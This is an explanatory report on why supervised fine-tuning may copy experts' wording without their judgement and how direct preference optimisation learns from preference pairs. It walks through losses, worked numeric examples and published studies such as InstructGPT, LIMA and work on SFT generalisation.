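# Teaching expert judgement to language models: the limits of supervised fine-tuning, and what direct preference optimisation adds

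## Learning from experts' answers and from their choices

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further for tasks such as answering questions or commenting on a pupil's essay. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they supply pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark one of each pair as preferred. Training then raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

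Developers who want a model to do an expert's work often use SFT first, then DPO. The usual argument for adding DPO is that a model learns how experts write from their answers, but learns how they choose from their preferences between pairs of answers. Researchers have tried this approach in teaching, medicine, research evaluation, finance and statistics, and the argument has held up better in some fields than in others.

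### Tokens, probabilities and the SFT loss

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the tokens so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes new probabilities for the next token. After "all" is added, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

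The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A real answer may have hundreds of tokens, so its probability is tiny. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the expert's answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The SFT loss for that answer is

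$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Each term is zero if the model gave the expert's next token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability shrinks. In the toy example the two terms are 0.82 and 0.26 (using natural logarithms), for a loss of 1.08. Training computes the loss on many examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Some programs divide the sum by the number of tokens, which changes how much long answers count relative to short ones.

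During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model predicts each token from the expert's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Textbooks call this teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that SFT keeps the next-token objective of the original training and changes only the texts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

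### Correcting the sentence or asking about it

In this report, expert judgement means an expert's ability to choose well among plausible options in a particular case, including when no written rule determines the choice.

Suppose a teacher is marking a pupil's essay about driverless cars. The first paragraph argues that they will make roads safer, but the third begins, "Their is no way to trust them." The teacher can correct "Their" to "There", or leave the spelling alone, point out that the sentence seems to contradict the first paragraph, and ask how both can be true. Both comments are accurate, and no style guide forbids either. The pupil can fix the spelling in two seconds but may need an evening to answer the question. Whether that evening is well spent depends on the pupil and on whether this is a first draft or the last one.

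The two comments come from the coding scheme in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares 3,021 comments by 61 experienced American teachers with comments by six language models. Corrections made up 25% of the teachers' comments and 56% of the models'. This large difference is only indirect evidence about judgement, because a model that made corrections 25% of the time, in random places, would match the teachers' proportion without having any of their judgement.

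A model might acquire three things from these teachers. The first is their wording, which is brief, addressed to the pupil, and includes a quotation from the essay. The second is their knowledge, such as the difference between "their" and "there", or the fact that two claims conflict. The third is the ability to choose between correcting and asking in a new case as these teachers would. A model can acquire the first two without the third, and each of its comments will look fine on its own.

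The course notes in RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* attribute a model's knowledge and broad abilities to its original training, and describe SFT as teaching the question-and-answer format. On that account, SFT mostly adds wording. Tan and colleagues similarly write that training on teachers' demonstrations encourages models to reproduce patterns of expression rather than the judgement behind them. This is their interpretation, because their experiments measured how varied the comments were, not whether a particular comment was right for a particular pupil.

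Supervised fine-tuning can arguably teach a model about teachers' choices, because each comment already records one. To give high probability to the comments that teachers wrote, the model has to give high probability to "Change" as the first word for some essays and to "How" for others. It cannot do that reliably unless its computation tracks when teachers correct and when they ask, and nothing in the training loss prevents it from learning this. However, when a teacher asks a question, the data do not include the correction that the teacher considered and dropped.

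### Demonstrations, preference pairs and the two-stage pipeline

A demonstration is a prompt and an answer the model should learn to reproduce. A preference pair also includes the alternative, so it has two answers to one prompt, with the better one marked. For the driverless-car essay, the pair would contain both comments, with the question marked as better. The mark does not include a reason, so if the preferred comment is also longer and politer, the pair alone does not show which difference mattered.

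People can produce preference pairs by comparing two answers directly, by picking the best of several, which yields one pair for each rejected answer, or by ranking a set, which yields a pair for every two answers in it. Some developers collect votes from web forums, and some have another language model compare the answers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that expressing a preference, unlike giving a demonstration, requires only an opinion about the result, not knowledge of how to produce it. This appeals to anyone who has to pay specialists by the hour. But anyone can have an opinion about a treatment plan, so a preference pair contains expert judgement only if an expert made the choice.

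Researchers had already trained models in this order to summarise text when OpenAI applied it to a much broader range of requests with InstructGPT, a set of models that it built from its earlier model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (about 13,000 prompts).
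2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a separate model that outputs a score for an answer.
3. The team then trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

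SFT had to come first because most of the answers that the contractors ranked came from the SFT model. After the later steps, labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large SFT model about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found in 2022 that the SFT loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the demonstrations, while further passes kept improving the ratings that people gave. Matching the written answers more closely was therefore not the same as producing answers that people rated more highly.

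The screening test selected contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, not experts such as teachers or doctors. InstructGPT showed that a model can learn from ordinary people's choices among everyday answers. Later work extended this to specialists, and that extension needs its own evidence.

DPO, introduced in 2023, made the second stage much simpler because it trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The two-stage pipeline is SFT on demonstrations followed by DPO on preference pairs, and many developers now add reinforcement learning after it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such model in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI, where they work, publishes its training data and code along with the weights. The 7-billion-weight reasoning version went through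 SFT on 2.27 million demonstrations, DPO on 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The last stage builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in which the model produces several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

Those 200,000 pairs were built without expert choices, by taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model would usually be better. More SFT on the preferred answers lowered an SFT model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, each paired with its rejected counterpart, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the preferred answers were worse than the demonstrations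 the model had already learned from, so imitating them made it worse, while the contrast between good and bad answers still helped it improve.

This is good evidence that a comparison can contain information that a single answer does not. It is weaker evidence for the argument about experts, because most of those benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and "preferred" meant only "from the larger model". It does not show whether a model can learn a specialist's finer preferences in the same way.

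### Four ways of measuring success

Studies of expert judgement mostly use some mix of four measurements, and a model can do well on any one of them for the wrong reason.

The most direct test is to count how often the model's decisions match those of experts on cases kept out of training. But experts also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group 77.3%, on tasks much easier than a diagnosis. An agreement rate of 75% might therefore be close to the best a model can achieve. It might also be no better than always guessing the most common decision. In the essay study, 25% of the teachers' comments were corrections, so a program that always predicted "no correction" would be right about that one choice 75% of the time without reading any essays. Interpreting the rate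 therefore requires knowing how often the experts agree and how common the most frequent decision is, and even then a high rate doesn't show that the experts were right.

In a blinded expert comparison, specialists read two answers without knowing which model or person wrote each, and say which is better. This lets them credit good answers that differ from the recorded one. But they judge a text, usually without seeing the patient or pupil, and may prefer an answer because it is fluent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem: their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the prompt writers wanted. Expert time is also expensive, so samples are likely to be small.

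A language model can cheaply replace a person in grading or comparing answers, thousands at a time. Tan and colleagues used a panel of three small models to check whether mathematics problems were solvable and on topic, then reviewed all 1,616 cases in which the panel had split and overturned the majority's verdict in 26.2% of them. These were the hard cases, so the panel's overall error rate was presumably much lower. A stronger model did better on disputes over essay comments. The researchers reviewed 5,000 cases in which it had overruled the panel, and agreed with the stronger model in 96% of them. I worry less about empty answers that pass inspection than about outright errors.

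It is harder to detect, though. Small models that the team fine-tuned on teachers' comments resorted to stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" Such questions can meet every criterion on a judge's list and still not help the pupil.

General benchmarks are fixed public tests in areas such as arithmetic, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. They help detect forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning lowered scores on several tests of reading comprehension and translation until they mixed some of the original training text back in. An average can hide such a loss. For example, the DPO run that raised Olmo 3's average to 72.9 also lowered its score on one instruction-following test from 79.7 to 75.2.

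Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can mark, but much of what people want from a model is harder to mark that way. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. When the InstructGPT team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a large collection of benchmark-style tasks, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time.

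## Why training on expert answers can copy form without judgement

The usual argument, as Verma (2026) summarises it in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, is that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and preference tuning teaches taste. This is a decent rule of thumb, but it does not explain why a model trained on thousands of an expert's decisions would fail to learn how the expert decides. The explanation has several parts, some with much better evidence than others.

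### One deciding token among forty

The SFT loss gives every token in the expert's answer the same weight, though most of those tokens are phrasing. When the teacher commenting on the driverless-car essay decides to ask a question, only the first word or two reflect that decision.

Take an invented answer with 39 tokens of phrasing and one token that carries the decision, such as the name of the drug in a doctor's letter. Two models give these probabilities to the expert's tokens:

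| | Each phrasing token | Deciding token | Loss from phrasing | Loss from decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.11 | 0.69 | 4.80 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 0.05 | 5.04 |

Model A has the lower loss even though it gives the expert's drug only an even chance. Its advantage of two percentage points on each of 39 phrasing tokens lowers its total loss by 0.88 relative to model B, while model B's near-certainty about the drug lowers its own by only 0.64 relative to model A. With 28 phrasing tokens, model B would have the lower loss. A developer who chooses between models by their loss on unseen answers can therefore choose the one with worse judgement, and long answers make this more likely. The problem nearly disappears when the answer is only a verdict, as in some of the work on research and investment decisions.

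Both the InstructGPT team and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw a mismatch like this between loss and quality in practice. The LIMA team measured perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 unseen answers from the Stack Exchange forums got worse, while ChatGPT's grades for the model's own answers got better. The team therefore picked the final version by hand, using 50 test prompts, instead of relying on perplexity. Neither team checked which tokens were responsible, so these results are consistent with the example but don't confirm it.

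The example compares two finished models and does not show that training would stop at model A. According to *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), the upward push on a demonstrated token is one minus its current probability. For model A, that is 0.50 on the drug's name and 0.10 on each of the 39 phrasing tokens, which adds up to 3.9 for the phrasing. Unless these pushes conflict, further training improves model A on both the drug's name and the phrasing.

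There is also a general result. Let $p$ be the distribution of answers that experts would write to a prompt $x$. The average SFT loss on those answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of $p$, measures how much the experts' answers vary, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the experts'. The loss is therefore lowest when the model makes each decision as often as the experts do. With enough data and capacity, a model trained to minimise the loss would learn the experts' decisions as well as their phrasing. Real projects have a few thousand demonstrations and stop training early, so it matters which errors add little to the loss.

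In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how few tokens determine whether a mathematical solution is correct. They took a model's correct solutions to school word problems, replaced one token at a time with the model's second or third choice, and let the model finish from there. If both replacements led to a wrong answer, they called the original token critical. They then trained on the critical tokens alone, usually fewer than 12% of the total.

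A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 59.2 on eleven mathematics benchmarks, against 52.8 with ordinary SFT. On medical exam questions it scored 49.8, against 46.4. A Llama model gained only half a point in mathematics. Choosing the same share of tokens by a cruder rule, such as picking those the model was most uncertain about, raised the Qwen model's mathematics average to 55.4, so some of the gain may come from training on fewer tokens.

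This method needs an answer that a program can mark, and no program can check whether swapping one word in a teacher's comment has made the comment wrong. Other methods set the weights from a model's own probabilities. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, uses a frozen copy of the starting model that receives extra information, and this beat standard SFT in mathematics and programming. But an improbable word in an expert's answer may be its best insight or a typing error, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that probability alone is a poor way to tell a hard step from a noisy token.

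### Missing alternatives and missing reasons

Demonstrations don't show what the expert rejected, so SFT cannot single it out. At each position, training raises the demonstrated token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the teacher's comment begins with "How", and the model gives a probability of 0.3 each to "Change", which would start a correction, and "Why", which might start an equally good question. Training lowers both scores by the same amount.

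Weighting the tokens does not solve this. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that a weight of zero or more can strengthen or weaken the pull towards a demonstrated token but cannot reverse it. A model can still learn the teachers' habits from many essays, but the data look the same whether the teachers rejected a correction or never thought of it.

Expert answers usually leave out the reasons too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, measured how much this omission hurts training in mathematics. They collected about 20,000 problems with correct solutions from a larger model. Each solution had a long stretch of working, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy step-by-step summary. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on the full text and another on the summaries alone.

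| | Before training | Summaries only | Working and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| Quality of open-ended answers, as scored by a reward model | 0.53 | 2.11 | 1.42 |

Training on summaries taught the model to write answers that followed instructions well and scored highly for quality, but barely improved its performance on hard mathematics. This is one of the clearest published examples of a model learning form. Training on the full text may have worked better partly because a model that writes out its working generates more tokens, and so does more computation, before it answers. But Ren and colleagues also trained the model on worked attempts at Countdown, a simple game of reaching a target number by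 arithmetic, and its score on competition mathematics rose to 41.7%. Those attempts contain no competition mathematics, so the model presumably picked up habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end.

A teacher's comment is like a summary of the teacher's reasoning, or just the conclusion. Developers could ask teachers to write down their reasons, but this would cost more, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be why they made the choice.

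Sometimes the prompt also omits facts that the expert used to choose an answer. The teacher knows whether the driverless-car essay is a first draft. If the prompt omits this, the training data will pair near-identical prompts with different comments, and a model can at best learn to give each kind of comment as often as it appears in the data. Training longer or using a different loss would not recover the missing fact.

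### Continuing its own text

During training, teacher forcing supplies the expert's earlier tokens, but in use the model has to continue its own text. If the deciding token comes last in the invented answer, model A reaches it through the expert's exact wording in only 1.6% of its answers ($0.90^{39}$), yet the loss measured its decision only after that exact wording. Most departures from the expert's wording are harmless synonyms. But if a treatment plan begins by naming the wrong problem, the model has to continue a text that no expert would have written, and the demonstrations contain no examples of recovering from one.

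Demonstrations help more when they resemble the model's own writing. Ruan and colleagues trained OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on solutions by a Qwen model, and it scored 4.7 points lower than after training on its own correct solutions. A smaller Qwen model gained 3.0 points from the same Qwen solutions. A human specialist's prose is probably further from a model's own writing than another model's is, though this experiment did not include any.

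*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on both expert solutions and its own. On problems of middling difficulty, the model makes several attempts. The method keeps the correct ones as extra demonstrations and gives the expert's solution less weight the more often the model succeeds. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 13.5 for plain SFT. Without the model's own attempts, the method still averaged 25.1, so most of the improvement came from its other changes, such as weighting tokens by the model's confidence. In this experiment, the mismatch between the expert's text and the model's was a real problem but not the largest one.

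### Two experiments from May 2023

In early 2023 many developers believed they could cheaply match ChatGPT by fine-tuning a free model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of training data. Their broad dataset contained about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online and some 37,000 other ChatGPT answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the best model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

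The form had carried over almost completely. A second answer from ChatGPT to the same prompt shows how closely even ChatGPT matched itself:

| | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

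Imitation had not improved the model's factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before training and 15 after training on the broad imitation dataset, while ChatGPT scored 31. The crowd workers had missed this. In one example, the imitation model explained a technical method with the same opening, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but the explanation was wrong throughout.

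Imitation partly succeeded in one of the same study's experiments, although the paper's title suggests that it fails in general. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the model on about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, which closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. Demonstrations of the specific skill worked much better than a large, broad collection of examples. That is encouraging for someone who wants a model to do one specialist's job, although recalling facts is a different skill from choosing between two defensible treatments.

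Zhou and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion from their LIMA experiment, published the same month. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, 750 from web forums and how-to sites and 250 that they wrote themselves or took from a task collection. They used no preference data. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, and rated LIMA's equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had been trained on human preferences.

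From this the team argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training teaches it which format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. In tests on a smaller model, varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while a sixteenfold increase in the number of examples did not. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45% to 76%.

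The two teams agreed about what SFT does but disagreed about how much it matters. A few good demonstrations may be enough to bring out an ability that a model already gained in its original training. If the model lacks that ability, they produce a confident style with little ability behind it. Whether demonstrations can bring out expert judgement therefore depends on whether the model already has the beginnings of it, which neither experiment tested. LIMA's percentages also came from crowd workers, whom a confident style had fooled in the ChatGPT study. When the LIMA team graded 50 answers themselves, they rated half excellent and failed six.

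Later research has partly supported the hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews work in which SFT mainly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens. But *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had properly defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters offered quite different kinds of evidence and critics used the lack of definitions against the hypothesis.

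### Does SFT only memorise?

Judgement is needed for new cases, so it matters whether SFT works beyond its training data. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule in both tests.

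The team started an 11-billion-weight Llama model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal computation. In the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with SFT. In text navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. Changing the pictures had a similar effect. After training on black cards, RL raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

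In the version with pictures, more SFT also made the model worse at recognising the cards. Chu and colleagues guess that the model overfitted the calculation tokens, which outnumber those that name the cards. This would be the token-weighting problem again, but they did not test the explanation. Their title understates the value of SFT a little, because every RL run in the text card game failed without initial SFT.

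Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and then looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none in which the prompt replaced the commands with letters or numbers. The team then gave it prompts with the new commands but scored its answers by the old ones, and it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training. (The Qwen model's failure in the card game did not fit this explanation, though a Llama model's did.)

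So the researchers changed the data but kept the same loss. In some runs, they used random words as commands and defined them in each prompt. In others, they added written reasoning to the demonstrations.

| Qwen model on Sokoban | Ordinary puzzles | Commands as letters | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| With varied commands | 91% | 92% | 9% |
| With written reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% |
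| With both | 100% | 97% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 10% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the instruction, and written reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. SFT with both beat RL on nearly every test. The one exception in the card game was the five-card test, where the Llama model scored 37% with RL and 23% with SFT. RL was not always a strong baseline, since the Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL training.

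Ren and colleagues saw the usual pattern after one pass through the data, with large gains in mathematics and small or negative changes elsewhere. When they continued to eight passes, several of the other scores dipped and then rose above their starting point. This improvement required a capable model. Weaker models trained on the same solutions copied their length but gained little, so demonstrations that teach one model a method can teach another only its form.

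Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that the usual comparison between RL and SFT is uneven. In their set-up, RL used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT used one correct solution. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 in total, it matched RL on reasoning tests outside mathematics, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better. Even with datasets of equal size, solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model worked better than solutions from a larger, stronger model.

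These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise. They are weaker evidence that SFT on expert demonstrations would generalise, because Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model already trained with RL on each task, and discarded the wrong answers. In the best mixture of Hou and colleagues, 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model. SFT generalised well when its training data came from RL-trained models, in tasks where a program can check the answer. A few thousand comments by teachers, all answering the same instruction and without reasons, are much more like the data on which SFT failed to generalise.

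### Inside a fine-tuned model

If SFT changed only style, the changes inside the model might also be confined to style. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) looked for these changes in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, after separate training on four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, school arithmetic, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools.

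Chopra first compared the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, before and after SFT. They barely changed, and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.96 everywhere. Chopra then passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, many of which people can describe in words. The features changed much more, with similarity falling to 0.557 in a late layer after training on the sentence task. Some of this drop may occur because the autoencoder switches a feature on only above a threshold, so small shifts in the activations can turn features on or off.

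Many of the disturbed features had no obvious connection to the task. In the late layer, four of the ten features that Chopra classified for the sentence task were related to programming, as were five of the twenty for arithmetic, though neither task involves programming. For refusal training, Chopra listed 30 disturbed features in an early layer and 10 in a later one. But Chopra took the ten most disturbed features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts show only that there were three such directions in the early layer and one in the later layer.

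*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares how SFT and RL change a model internally. SFT quickly added specialised features that then stabilised, while RL changed features more gradually and kept more of the original model's features. The researchers also found a small set of features that affected performance across tasks. Switching these off made the RL-trained model worse, and amplifying them in the original model improved it on tasks it had not trained on.

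Both studies suggest that SFT changes more than a model's wording, but neither measured expert judgement. Chopra's evidence comes from one very small model and does not link the disturbed features to better or worse decisions.

### Limits of the data and limits of the loss

Several of these failures come from the data, and developers can fix them without changing the loss function. They can vary the instructions, include the expert's reasoning and the facts the expert knew, and collect more cases. A developer with a limited budget for specialists should probably spend some of it on these fixes before trying another training method.

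Two limits would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. The first is that training fits the model to the experts as a group. If 60 of 100 teachers would correct the spelling and 40 would ask the question, the best-fitting model corrects the spelling 60% of the time, even if the 40 are the better teachers. A developer can avoid this by choosing the teachers more carefully, but then the developer supplies the judgement about who is good.

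The second is that SFT treats every answer in its data as one to imitate. Hou and colleagues found that adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers to 39,000 correct ones improved their model, perhaps because failed attempts in mathematics still contain many correct steps. The same may well not hold for treatment plans. If a specialist considers two plans and turns one down, SFT can use the rejected plan only by making the model more likely to write it.

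## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs

DPO can train a model away from a treatment plan that a specialist has rejected. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method from the last two steps of the InstructGPT procedure, the reward model and reinforcement learning. They showed that, under the same assumptions, minimising a single loss on the preference pairs gives the same solution as those two steps.

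### From a choice to a loss

The derivation starts with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

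Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This is a strong assumption for expert judgement. If 60 of 100 teachers would rather correct the spelling in the driverless-car essay and 40 would rather ask the question, the formula scores the correction higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. It treats the disagreement as noise around one shared scale and cannot represent two groups of teachers who each have good reasons.

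Next comes the objective that the reinforcement learning step tries to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty, scaled by the positive number $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers for which the reward scores are unreliable, or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

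This objective has an exact solution. Because the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's answers, the objective equals

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, but it becomes one after division by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$. Call that distribution $\pi^*$. The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The model has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best model is

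$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model gives the correction 60% and the question 40%, and the question's reward is higher by 0.1. The question's probability rises to 64% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 42% with $\beta = 1$.

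For real answers this formula is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the expert's choice that contains two language models and no reward model. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to give high probability to the recorded choices yields the DPO loss. Write $\Delta_w$ for the change in the preferred answer's log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ for the same change in the rejected answer's.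 The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w - \Delta_l]\big).$$

An answer's implicit reward is its change multiplied by $\beta$. Any set of rewards can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt, provided that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

### One pair, with numbers

Take an invented pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and these log-probabilities:

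| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −41 | −1 |
| Rejected answer | −38 | −49 | −11 |

Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the bracket in the loss is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. After training, the bracket is $-1 - (-11) = 10$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(1)$, or 0.313. The loss has more than halved, although the preferred answer is less likely than it was before training.

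The gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss, is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. Training moves the other way, so it pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model gets it right. In the example it falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so a pair that the model has mastered gradually stops affecting it.

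This factor turned out to be essential. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones without it. The resulting model, asked to summarise Reddit posts, wrote the word "when" over and over.

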